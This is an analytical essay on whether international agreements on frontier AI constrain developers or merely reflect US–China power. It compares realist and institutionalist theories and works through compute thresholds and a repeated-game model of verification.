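# Do international AI agreements constrain frontier developers, or only reflect the balance of power?

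## What an agreement on frontier AI is, and what it means for one to constrain

International agreements on frontier AI are promises about how developers build, test and release the most capable AI models. Governments make some of these promises to one another, and companies make others to governments. Frontier developers are the companies or state bodies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba some months behind. Since 2023, governments have held summits and signed declarations, the European Union has passed a binding law, and several groups have drafted treaties that would cap the computing power a developer may use. Scholars disagree about whether these efforts change what powerful states and companies do or mostly record what the signatories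 had already decided.

A company can keep a pledge that has not changed what it does. On 29 September 2026, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a list of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories undertake to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. If one of them trains a new model next year and tests it for hacking skills before release, it will have kept its word. But the pledge probably won't have caused the testing, since developers were already running such tests and publishing the results. The pledge is more likely to have an effect through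 the outside auditor and the board committee, though the accord specifies no common auditor or single testing method, so a company can choose something close to what it does now.

Compliance is behaviour that matches what a rule says, whatever the reason for it. Constraint is a change in behaviour that would not have happened without the agreement. A driver whose van cannot go faster than 100 kilometres an hour complies with a limit of 120, but would drive the same way without it. If another driver slows from 160 to 130 because of the limit, it has constrained them even though they are still breaking it. A compliance record therefore cannot show on its own how much an agreement constrains its parties. The depth of cooperation is how far an agreement requires its parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the parties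 would have done if they had never signed.

### The kinds of instrument

Governments and companies use several kinds of instruments that people often call "agreements". They differ in who owes what to whom, and in what happens to a party that doesn't do what it agreed to.

| Instrument | Example | Who promises what to whom | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Governments tell one another that they will cooperate on AI risks | Embarrassment at most |
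| Company pledge | White House Accord, 2026 | Companies tell a government and the public that they will run certain checks | Bad publicity, but no legal penalty |
| Incident channel between two states | Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Each government undertakes to keep its end of the line working and to pass messages on quickly | The other side stops relying on the line |
| Domestic law | EU AI Act, which works like domestic law across the member states | Nobody promises anything; legislators give orders to companies that offer models in their market | Fines |
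| Treaty in force | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | States without nuclear weapons promise the other parties not to acquire them, and accept inspections | Referral to the UN Security Council, and possibly sanctions |
| Drafted treaty | Proposals for a cap on training compute | Nobody, until states sign and ratify | Nothing yet |
| Export control | US limits on sales of AI chips to China | Nobody promises anything; a government gives orders to its own exporters | Fines or prosecution for the exporter |

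Domestic law and export control are the only instruments here with legal penalties that fall directly on a company, and neither is an agreement. Export controls still belong in the comparison because they can constrain a party that has not consented to them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules in 2026 on how data centres lend computing capacity to Chinese entities, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has allegedly delayed its releases because it lacks advanced chips. If that account is right, an American rule that China's government never agreed to changed the conduct of a Chinese company.

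Drafted treaties are much stronger on paper than declarations, but even a ratified treaty needs a way to secure compliance. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which an international network of government testing bodies, the AI safety institutes, could order a developer to pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a hypothetical cap on training compute signed by China and the NATO members, and assumes pessimistically that no signatory has the technical means to halt another's AI development. Finke concludes that a great power's main reason to comply would then be to avoid damage to its reputation. On that assumption, the cap would be legally binding, but the penalty for breaking it would be similar to the penalty for breaking a declaration.

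### Two links

Treaties bind states, but most of the organisations that train frontier models are companies. For an international agreement to constrain them, states must bind one another, and each state must then bind the companies on its territory.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that each government first require its own developers to give notice of large training runs, open their data centres to audit and submit their models to independent tests. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then check the national regimes against a common standard, and a state that failed could not import advanced chips.

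Either link can fail while the other holds. The EU AI Act has the link from public authority to company, but it doesn't commit the United States or China to anything. Scholefield and colleagues collect three reasons researchers give for wanting more than domestic law: the hardware supply chain is global, so verifying compliance requires international cooperation; the harms also cross borders; and competing states may neglect safety if each has to act alone.

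The opposite failure is a government that signs a limit and then passes no law, or passes one and cannot make its companies obey. This is a real concern in the United States. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the US government's roughly $3.3 billion of non-defence AI research spending in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. He adds that the leading companies understand their technology better than the regulators do. The state also depends on these companies. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. In China, Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, even though the interests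 of companies and the state do not always overlap. The second link, from government to company, is probably firmer there, if the Party wants it to hold.

### Why proposals aim at computing power

Most proposed limits fall on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, for instance. The total is a simple product:

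training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, has a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If 10,000 of them run at 40 per cent of that peak, they perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. A 90-day run then comes to about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, somewhat more than the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> that Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

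A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a rule applies. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the thresholds in laws and proposals. These span a factor of 100,000, from the lowest, in a draft treaty by the campaigners Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to the highest, in American bills and orders. The right-hand column below shows how long the cluster just described would take to reach each threshold.

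| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | About 4 minutes |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | Draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | About 7 hours |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | An academic proposal for certifying how states govern civilian AI | About 3 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act; proposal by the campaign group PauseAI | About 29 days |
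| 10<sup>26</sup> | President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked; California's Senate Bill 1047, vetoed | About 9½ months |

An agreement's depth depends heavily on how high it sets the compute threshold. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and would have been over the lowest threshold. The threshold in Biden's order was above every model known when he signed it. Depth also depends on what happens at the threshold, where proposals range from a duty to report to a prohibition.

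Compute appeals to people who design limits because it is physical. Scholefield and colleagues quote an earlier paper that calls it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable": outsiders can find the sites, suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and inspectors can count them. Algorithms and training data have these properties to a lesser degree. Belfield estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a single training run could reach 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, 10,000 times the figure for GPT-4. The data centre would be hard to hide, since it would hold tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and draw 5 gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people. The supply chain is also narrow. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group monitors has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

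Compute is still only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for danger. Researchers have observed that models improve with more compute, but no law of nature guarantees it. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Some researchers would revise it every couple of months.

There is also a dispute about which stages of training to count. Developers first pre-train a model on large amounts of text and then post-train it, chiefly by reinforcement learning on tasks, and some thresholds might cover pre-training alone. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an industry estimate that pre-training fell from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026, while post-training rose from about 5 per cent to 55. A rule that counted only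 pre-training would miss most of the work that now goes into a frontier model. More broadly, Belfield concedes that the whole case for governing through compute weakens if scaling stops producing gains, if algorithms improve sharply or if developers learn to spread training over many scattered sites.

### Who holds power now

The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. The imbalance is larger among the leading developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American companies have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even after counting what the Chinese companies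 rent abroad.

A few companies hold most of the American share of this power. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier champions and a changing group of dozens in China. Under an agreement, Washington would therefore have few companies to bind, while Beijing would have more.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have no leading AI developer, but each could interrupt the supply of advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of these chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Much of the fast memory comes from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. An interruption would hurt China most. Qian argues that advanced chips and memory are the binding constraint there, and that abundant electricity cannot make up for a lack of them.

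Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average and by four to fourteen months overall. Its data stop at the end of 2025. The newest estimate, from ChinaTalk, is six to seven months for released models, plus about two more because American companies often hold back their best models for months before release. ChinaTalk also estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not build on American developers' work, mainly through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

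Other measurements are similar. *China is falling behind in the AI race*, from The Decoder, reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the gap could grow to nine months as restrictions on chips and distillation take effect.

The estimates in months suggest a gap of six to eight months between released American and Chinese models, and perhaps eight to ten once unreleased American ones are counted. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese lag at just 3 per cent in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure compares scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's model had 81.1 points and Anthropic's best 83.4. On a broader index from the testing firm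 Artificial Analysis, the leading public American model scored 65 in late November and the leading Chinese one 47. The estimates in months are the better guide because they draw on many tests, and a difference of a few points on one test can represent months of work.

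## The realist case: agreements record what powerful states already want

Realism, a school of international relations, explains agreements by the power and interests of the strongest states. For a realist, the American lead over China in chips and models is a better guide to the future of AI agreements than the wording of any declaration. On this view, the United States won't sign away an advantage it can keep and China won't promise to stay behind, so any agreement between them will mostly describe what each had already decided to do.

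### From five assumptions to weak institutions

The best-known statement of this view comes from a political scientist at the University of Chicago. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, wrote against the hope, common in Western capitals after the Cold War, that bodies such as NATO and the European Community could keep the peace. His argument starts from five assumptions about the international system:

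1. No authority stands above states. Realists call this anarchy, by which they mean the lack of a world government, not disorder.
2. Every state has some military power that it could use to hurt others.
3. No state can be certain what another intends, and intentions can change.
4. States want above all to survive.
5. States think strategically about how to survive, though with poor information they sometimes miscalculate.

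Together, these assumptions can make states aggressive, although none does so by itself and the wish to survive is purely defensive. A state has good reason to fear others if they could attack it, it cannot read their intentions and it has nobody to call for help. It must look after itself, and it treats its alliances as temporary. Because the safest position is to be much stronger than everyone else, it tries to gain power relative to its rivals. They do the same, and all of them end up in a permanent competition for security, even if none of them wanted it.

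The step from wanting to survive to wanting as much power as possible is the weakest in the realist argument, and realists disagree about it. Some think states mainly want to preserve the existing balance of power. Keohane and Martin, two critics of realism, point out in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995) that the United States could have expected to become the strongest state in the world between the two world wars but did not try to. The disagreement matters for AI because a government that only wants to avoid falling behind might accept a limit that preserves the current balance of power, while one that wants the largest possible lead would refuse it.

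Mearsheimer defines institutions as rules that states negotiate about how they should cooperate and compete. No higher authority enforces these rules, so states choose whether to obey them. He argues that the most powerful states write the rules to keep or enlarge their share of power, and that institutions therefore reflect the distribution of power and have "no independent effect on state behavior". Elsewhere in the article he makes the weaker claim that their influence is "minimal". This is easier to defend, because refuting it would take many clear cases of constraint rather than one.

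His main example is NATO. He grants that it helped prevent a third world war, but he credits the balance between two armed blocs and sees NATO as the tool the Americans used to manage their side of it. He also accepts that rivals cooperate, and says the superpowers signed arms control agreements during the Cold War because the terms roughly matched the distribution of power and eased each side's fear of cheating. A signed AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore be consistent with realism.

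Cooperation that states would not have managed without an institution would be evidence that institutions matter, and this is close to the definition of constraint used here. Mearsheimer looks for it in two cases that institutionalist scholars had chosen. The International Energy Agency failed in the oil crisis of 1979, though its members were friendly democracies with strong reasons to cooperate. During the Falklands War of 1982, the European Community helped Britain persuade its partners to keep up sanctions on Argentina. But nobody gave up much in the deal, and Britain could have struck it with each partner separately. Two cases are weak support for a general conclusion, and Mearsheimer agrees that a final judgement needs more evidence.

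### Relative gains, and when they matter

Cheating is one obstacle to cooperation. Realists add another, which would remain even if nobody cheated. A state that gains from a deal may still refuse it because a rival would gain more, and could later use the difference against it. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), expressed the value of a deal to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

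where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds a gap. Suppose an AI agreement would be worth 6 to the United States and 10 to China. If the Americans did not care about the gap at all, k would be 0 and the deal would be worth the full 6. With k at 0.5, perhaps a reasonable figure for an ally, it would be worth 4. With k at 2 it would be worth −2, and the United States would turn down a deal that made it better off.

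There is evidence that governments think this way, even about their allies. Mearsheimer cites Grieco's study of American and European efforts to carry out trade agreements, in which success depended mainly on how the gains were divided, not on fears of cheating. Michael Mastanduno found similar worries about the division of gains in American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television.

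The argument depends on the size of k, and two papers from 1991 explain when k should be small. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* models states that care only about their own welfare but may be able to attack each other later. If a state could gain more from war than it would lose, a partner that gains more from cooperation now may use that advantage to attack later, so cooperation breaks down. If war would leave the attacker worse off, unequal gains do no harm and the states cooperate.

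Duncan Snidal argues in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern about relative gains discourages cooperation less when there are more states. Suppose two of ten equal states make a deal that gives one of them 10 and the other 12. The state with the smaller gain falls 2 behind its partner but pulls 10 ahead of each of the other eight, so even a state that cared only about its relative position might sign. If there were only two states, nothing would offset the loss of 2. Snidal concedes that relative gains still matter when there are two main players, or a few large states among many small ones.

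Mearsheimer replies that Powell's and Snidal's conditions for easy cooperation are rare, because weapons that clearly favour the defender are hard to identify and great powers have usually been few and unequal. He adds that Snidal's model assumes that partners share the gains equally, which removes the problem it is meant to study. Still, the papers let realists state their claim more precisely: relative gains block an agreement when there are few rivals and a small lead can become lasting dominance.

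Frontier AI closely fits the condition about numbers, since only the United States and China have large shares of the world's AI computing power. How a limit divides the gains also depends on its design. A ceiling on the size of a single training run would stop the leader first and let the follower catch up. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve the American advantage. A realist would expect the United States to reject the ceiling and China to reject the freeze.

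China's reaction to one proposal in September 2026 fits that expectation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development that would eventually include China, while the United States kept its restrictions on chip sales. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and confrontation, and the state-run Global Times called the proposal a Cold War playbook.

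Whether a lead in AI could become lasting dominance is much less certain. The idea is that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people, might use it to improve its economy, weapons and next AI systems faster than anyone could follow. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, contains conflicting views on how much this would change. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy a rival's whole arsenal at the first attempt, without being able to test the plan in advance, while the defender could use decoys, move weapons around and find other ways to deliver them. Even a state with a huge economic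 and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

If Fearon is right, then by Powell's logic the United States and China have more room to cooperate than a simple realist account would suggest. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that thinks its rival is close to a decisive lead may act on that belief even if it is wrong, and could even attack to prevent the lead. The Cold War supports Mueller's point, because both superpowers kept competing intensely for relative advantage even though they had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Fearon's analysis is probably the better guide to how an AI lead could affect a nuclear power, but Mueller's is probably more useful for predicting which agreements governments will sign.

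According to Keohane and Martin, Snidal's work also shows that relative gains have little effect when the absolute gains from cooperation are large. If both governments believed that an unrestrained race could end in catastrophe for both, a modest shift in the balance between them would look unimportant. In Grieco's formula, V and W would both be very large and the gap between them comparatively small. The dispute is therefore partly about how serious the danger is, because a government that doubts it will consider only the lead it is being asked to give up.

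### Interest and coercion in international law

In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner make a related argument about international law as a whole. They argue that states follow it when it suits them, and that the law itself gives them no further reason to comply. They attribute much apparent obedience to coincidence of interest, where each state does what it would have done whatever the others did. They attribute much of the rest to coercion, where a strong state makes a weaker one comply.

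One of Goldsmith and Posner's examples is an old rule that navies at war should not seize coastal fishing boats. The US Supreme Court treated it as binding law in 1900. Goldsmith and Posner think navies usually left the boats alone because they were worth little and navies had better uses for their warships, and that navies seized them when they had a military reason to. They accept that pairs of states that expect to deal with each other repeatedly can really cooperate, but they doubt that this extends to large groups.

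Examples of both coincidence of interest and coercion are easy to find in AI. Companies that pledge to run tests they already run are a case of coincidence of interest, although the parties are firms rather than states. American chip controls are a case of coercion without any agreement.

### Why the AI powers see little reason to agree

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, considers what each government would gain from an AI treaty and finds none with a good reason to lead. The United States has most of the frontier developers, so it could change their behavior through domestic law. It wants things from other countries, such as factories, military bases and help with export controls, but it doesn't want them to do more about AI regulation. Leicht claims no expertise on China's internal politics, and argues only that a process led by Beijing would fail because Washington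 would distrust anyone who joined it.

Verification would also put both powers' secrets at risk. Inspectors might need access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copied the weights could run the model. Even reporting a model's size or training compute would reveal something a government might prefer to hide. The middle powers have little to protect, but they also have no leverage, and the leading powers may suspect that any proposal from them is a scheme to catch up.

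Leicht thinks that agreements will come mainly after a shock has changed what governments want, such as a serious AI-enabled attack or a race that has become too expensive, and that they would then be narrow and hurried. This is a realist account of when agreements happen, but it allows for agreements that matter. Leicht's model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which did not last but which Iran mostly complied with.

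Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, also describes a deadlock. It says the United States has no incentive to limit its industry through a treaty, China cannot accept outside access to weights and training processes, and AGI promises an advantage rivals could not match. The analysis closely follows and cites Leicht, so the two should not count as independent support. Chatham House attributes the objection to inspection to China, whereas Leicht attributes it to both countries, which is more plausible because American companies guard their weights too.

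One part of Leicht's argument is now dated. Leicht saw a major obstacle in governments' disagreement about how important AI was and in the fact that most were barely paying attention. By September 2026 the head of China's Ministry of State Security was warning publicly about AI-enabled cyberattacks, and AI governance was expected to be on the agenda for a meeting between President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Governments are paying more attention, but their interests still conflict. Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", which is a relative-gains view.

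David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, put the American case in a television interview that month. Ronald Reagan's rule for nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union was to trust but verify. With China and AI, Sacks said, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", and a slowdown would let China win. On the Chinese side, an account linked to state media, quoted by the Associated Press, said that serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules worked equally well on its own companies.

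Sacks was arguing against limits on American companies, so his words are good evidence of what the administration wanted but not of whether verification is possible. They also combine two objections. Better inspection methods should make Washington more willing to sign if its concern is that China could cheat undetected, but even perfect inspection would make no difference if its concern is that the United States would lose its lead by slowing down.

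Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why inspection is so difficult to accept. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities with few other uses, but the same AI system often serves both civilian and military purposes. Inspectors looking for military uses would therefore have to search through a state's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could instead form a cartel that requires military AI to carry visible marks, such as separate hardware. Companies would join for access to government contracts and markets. A realist could easily accept this proposal because it relies on the self-interest of the strongest parties.

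### What would prove realists wrong

Realists can explain almost any agreement afterwards by saying that the parties must have wanted it. Keohane and Martin criticize this habit of making bold general claims, then adding exceptions for geography, history or domestic politics when a case contradicts them. To test the realist case, an observer has to establish what governments and developers want before they sign, using their budgets, construction plans and stated policies.

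| What realists should expect | What would count against them |
|---|---|
| Great powers accept limits only on things they had little wish to do | A government stops a large training run that a developer had planned and paid for, because of an agreement |
| Better verification does not produce a deal if the leader expects to lose its lead | The United States accepts a verified limit that lets China catch up |
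| A great power leaves or breaks an agreement once it becomes costly | It keeps to the limit for years at real cost, with no stronger state forcing it to |
| Terms change as the balance of power changes | China closes most of the gap, and the old terms still hold |

No single row would settle the matter. An American government might stop a training run because it feared the model, in which case it would have done so without any treaty. Other agreements would provide very little evidence either way. Realists would expect both powers to agree to a hotline for AI accidents, or to a joint effort to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, because these would serve both without weakening either's position.

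The predictions also cover only relations between states. Mearsheimer describes realism as treating states like billiard balls of different sizes, ignoring what is inside them. This is a serious limitation for AI because a realist can explain why Washington would refuse a treaty but has little to say about whether OpenAI or Google would obey one.

### Why states pay for institutions

Keohane and Martin's main objection is that powerful governments invest too much in institutions for them to matter as little as realists claim. Governments put money and reputation into NATO, the European Union and the world trade system, and they would have to be badly deluded to do so for nothing. Mearsheimer's forecasts had also gone wrong. In 1990 he expected that NATO might fall apart without the Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably weaken, but by 1995 both were taking in new members.

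*The False Premise of Realism* (Ruggie, 1995) points out that President Truman could have protected Western Europe with a unilateral American guarantee or a set of separate alliances. He chose a common promise to defend every member equally, over the objections of the diplomat George Kennan and other leading realists. The balance of power in 1949 was compatible with any of these arrangements, so it cannot by itself explain his choice. Ruggie thinks the choice had consequences, and that an alliance of separate, conditional promises would probably not have outlived the Cold War.

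Mearsheimer explains why states invest in institutions by arguing that Americans dislike realism, because it is pessimistic, treats war as a normal tool of policy, and makes no moral distinction between their country and its enemies. Leaders and scholars, he argues, therefore prefer theories that promise a more peaceful world, and they build institutions based on those theories. This explains why leaders praise institutions better than it explains why states spend money on them. It is also hard to reconcile with his own assumption that states think strategically about survival. His account of NATO as an American tool is a stronger explanation, because a state may well pay for a tool. But a tool worth paying for has some effect, so realists then have to argue that the United States could have got the same result without it.

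In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), Mearsheimer still holds the wider theory that competition between great powers is built into the system of modern states, and he traces that competition over the past 226 years.

The objection from spending is much weaker for AI than for NATO, because governments have so far spent little on controlling AI. Chatham House reports that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years and that the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act. It cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud computing companies will make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026. The British and European money also pays for national and regional bodies, so it is not evidence that the United States or China has invested in an institution that could limit its own developers.

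## The institutionalist case: agreements change what states choose to do

Institutionalists, like realists, assume that states look after themselves and that no authority above them enforces their promises. But institutionalists think an agreement can do more than record what each side had already decided. Two rivals can both want a deal and still fail to get one, because neither can see what the other is doing or be sure it will keep its word in later years. An agreement with inspections, regular meetings and penalties for cheating may remove that obstacle, so that both governments do something they would not have done without it.

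The best-known version of this argument concerns trade, money and oil, not weapons. After 1945 the United States organised many of the rich countries' economic agreements, but by the early 1980s its dominance was shrinking. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) asked whether cooperation could outlast that dominance. He adopted the realists' assumption that governments are rational and selfish, so that critics could not accuse him of relying on goodwill. He concluded that institutions "not only reflect, but also affect, the facts of world politics".

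### Why states with a common interest fail to cooperate

Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony. Governments are in harmony when the policy each prefers already suits the others, so none has to adjust. This is close to what Goldsmith and Posner call coincidence of interest. Governments cooperate when they change their policies to avoid a conflict between them. If Washington and Beijing each cancelled a training run because the other did, that would be both cooperation and constraint.

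A failure to cooperate therefore doesn't prove that two states' interests conflict. Keohane illustrates this with Romeo and Juliet, who both wanted to marry and died because a friar's message never arrived. His more useful comparison is the market for used cars, which the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970. Buyers can't tell a sound car from a defective one, so they offer less than a sound car is worth. Owners of sound cars then refuse to sell, so sales that would have suited both sides never happen. A government considering an AI treaty is in the buyer's position. Even if China promised to hold its developers to a limit and meant it, the United States could not tell that promise from a false one and would discount it. China would do the same to an American promise.

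Keohane thought openness was partly an advantage for a government, because partners who can see how it makes decisions have better reason to believe its promises. American officials often complained that their government leaked too much, which put them at a disadvantage against more secretive rivals. If Keohane is right, secrecy in Chinese ministries or American laboratories gives partners less reason to believe either AI power's promises.

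### What an institution adds

In principle, rivals could solve these problems by bargaining, without any institution. The economist Ronald Coase showed how. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. Cleaning up the factory would cost $10,000, while drying the washing indoors would cost the laundry $20,000. Even if the factory has every right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, leaving each $5,000 better off. But this depends on clear legal rights, complete information and free bargaining. World politics has none of these, and Keohane argues that governments build institutions to partly make up for their absence.

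He considers information the most important benefit. An organisation that monitors its members and shares the results reduces the risk that one of them will double-cross the rest. Institutions also make further deals easier to negotiate, because governments already have a forum, a staff and agreed definitions. If the United States and China had already agreed on how to count training compute, for instance, they could change a threshold at a regular meeting instead of negotiating a new treaty.

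Linking issues gives governments another reason to comply. Keohane imagines a government under pressure to protect its makers of nuts and bolts with an import quota. The quota might be worthwhile on its own, but if it breaks a trade agreement, the country may find it harder to open foreign markets for its semiconductors, so the government may decide against the quota.

Reputation has a similar effect over time, since a government known for breaking its word will find it harder to make good agreements. Keohane trusts reputation more than direct retaliation, which also hurts whoever carries it out. When he wrote, members of the world trade agreement had used its retaliation provisions only once, and ineffectively. But he notes that reputation gives a reason to comply only when a breach won't stay secret and the other parties can still retaliate effectively. An agreement on frontier AI might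 meet neither condition.

Trade rules changed how the American government protected its manufacturers in the 1970s, but they did not stop it from seeking protection. Import quotas would have been simpler and kept more of the profit at home, but they risked breaking the rules, so the government often negotiated "voluntary" limits with exporting countries instead. Many of these limits had loopholes that let imports keep rising quickly. AI developers under a compute cap would have a similar incentive to move work into whatever the cap didn't count.

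Keohane also argues that institutions are easier to keep than to create. Setting up the main trade and monetary agreements after the Second World War took a dominant United States, and creating the International Energy Agency took a sudden crisis. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, takes a similar view of AI cooperation between the United States and China. He expected little beyond a statement of principles from their September 2026 summit, and said that concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis", according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

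### The race as a repeated game

A simple game captures much of this argument. Two states, A and B, choose in each period whether to restrain their AI developers or race. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Some scholars use this game, the prisoner's dilemma, to explain why states rarely cooperate. Keohane answers that governments usually deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats today may lose the benefits of cooperation for years.

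Suppose each side holds back until it catches the other cheating, then races forever. The payoff is T (5) for cheating alone, R (3) when both hold back, and P (1) when both race. Let δ be the weight a government puts on the next period. At δ = 0.9, a gain next period is worth nine-tenths of the same gain now. A leader who expects AI to settle the contest within a few years would have a low δ. Let k be the number of periods before the other side discovers the cheating.

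Permanent restraint is worth

R + δR + δ<sup>2</sup>R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A cheat gets T for k periods and P in every period after that, which is worth

[T(1 − δ<sup>k</sup>) + Pδ<sup>k</sup>] / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − δ<sup>k</sup>) + Pδ<sup>k</sup>, which rearranges to

δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The left-hand side is the weight a government puts on the first period after discovery, so the government must care at least half as much about that period as about the present. This requires a δ of at least 0.5 if discovery takes one period, and at least about 0.84 if it takes four.

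A government with a δ of 0.8 would keep the agreement if its rival could catch it cheating within three periods, because 0.8<sup>3</sup> is 0.51. It would cheat if detection took four, because 0.8<sup>4</sup> is 0.41. Inspectors who cut the delay from four periods to three would therefore change its decision without either state becoming stronger or more trusting, which is the institutionalist claim in its simplest form.

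The condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. A state that expects the other to race still does best by racing. Governments also need a way to coordinate on the better outcome, and Keohane and Martin argue that institutions can help by making one form of cooperation the obvious choice.

### When a cheat can win for good

The game so far assumes that discovery puts the two states back on equal terms. A realist would object that a country could use the period of secret work to build a lead its rival never closes. Let q be the probability that, when its rival finds out, the cheat already has a permanent lead worth 5 in every later period. Otherwise it gets 1 per period, as before. Its average payoff after discovery is then 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q, and the condition becomes

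δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ (T − R) / [(1 − q)(T − P)] = 0.5 / (1 − q)

The table shows the lowest δ at which restraint holds.

| Periods before discovery (k) | q = 0 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | Restraint fails |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.91 | Restraint fails |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 | Restraint fails |

At q = 0.5, restraint fails for every δ below 1, even if discovery takes only one period. The cheat gets 5 per period until discovery and can then expect an average of 3 per period, the same as it would get from restraint.

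Realists and institutionalists can therefore share this model and disagree about k and q. David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump, took the pessimistic view of both. He said that the United States could not verify a deal with China, which in effect means that k is large. His warning in the same interview not to "just hand the whole ball game to China" implies that q is large too. James Fearon argues that an AI lead would not overturn nuclear deterrence, which suggests a smaller q. Relative gains would enter the model separately, by lowering the value of R to the state that gains less.

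The strongest institutionalist reply is that k and q are connected, because a cheat that goes unnoticed for longer can build a bigger lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models AI competition as a race between two blocs and compares kinds of agreement by how much they would improve the first defector's chance of winning. By that measure, it favours an agreement that relies on verification. Either side can suddenly abandon such an agreement, which may make it look fragile but also lets the other side respond immediately, before the defector has built a large lead.

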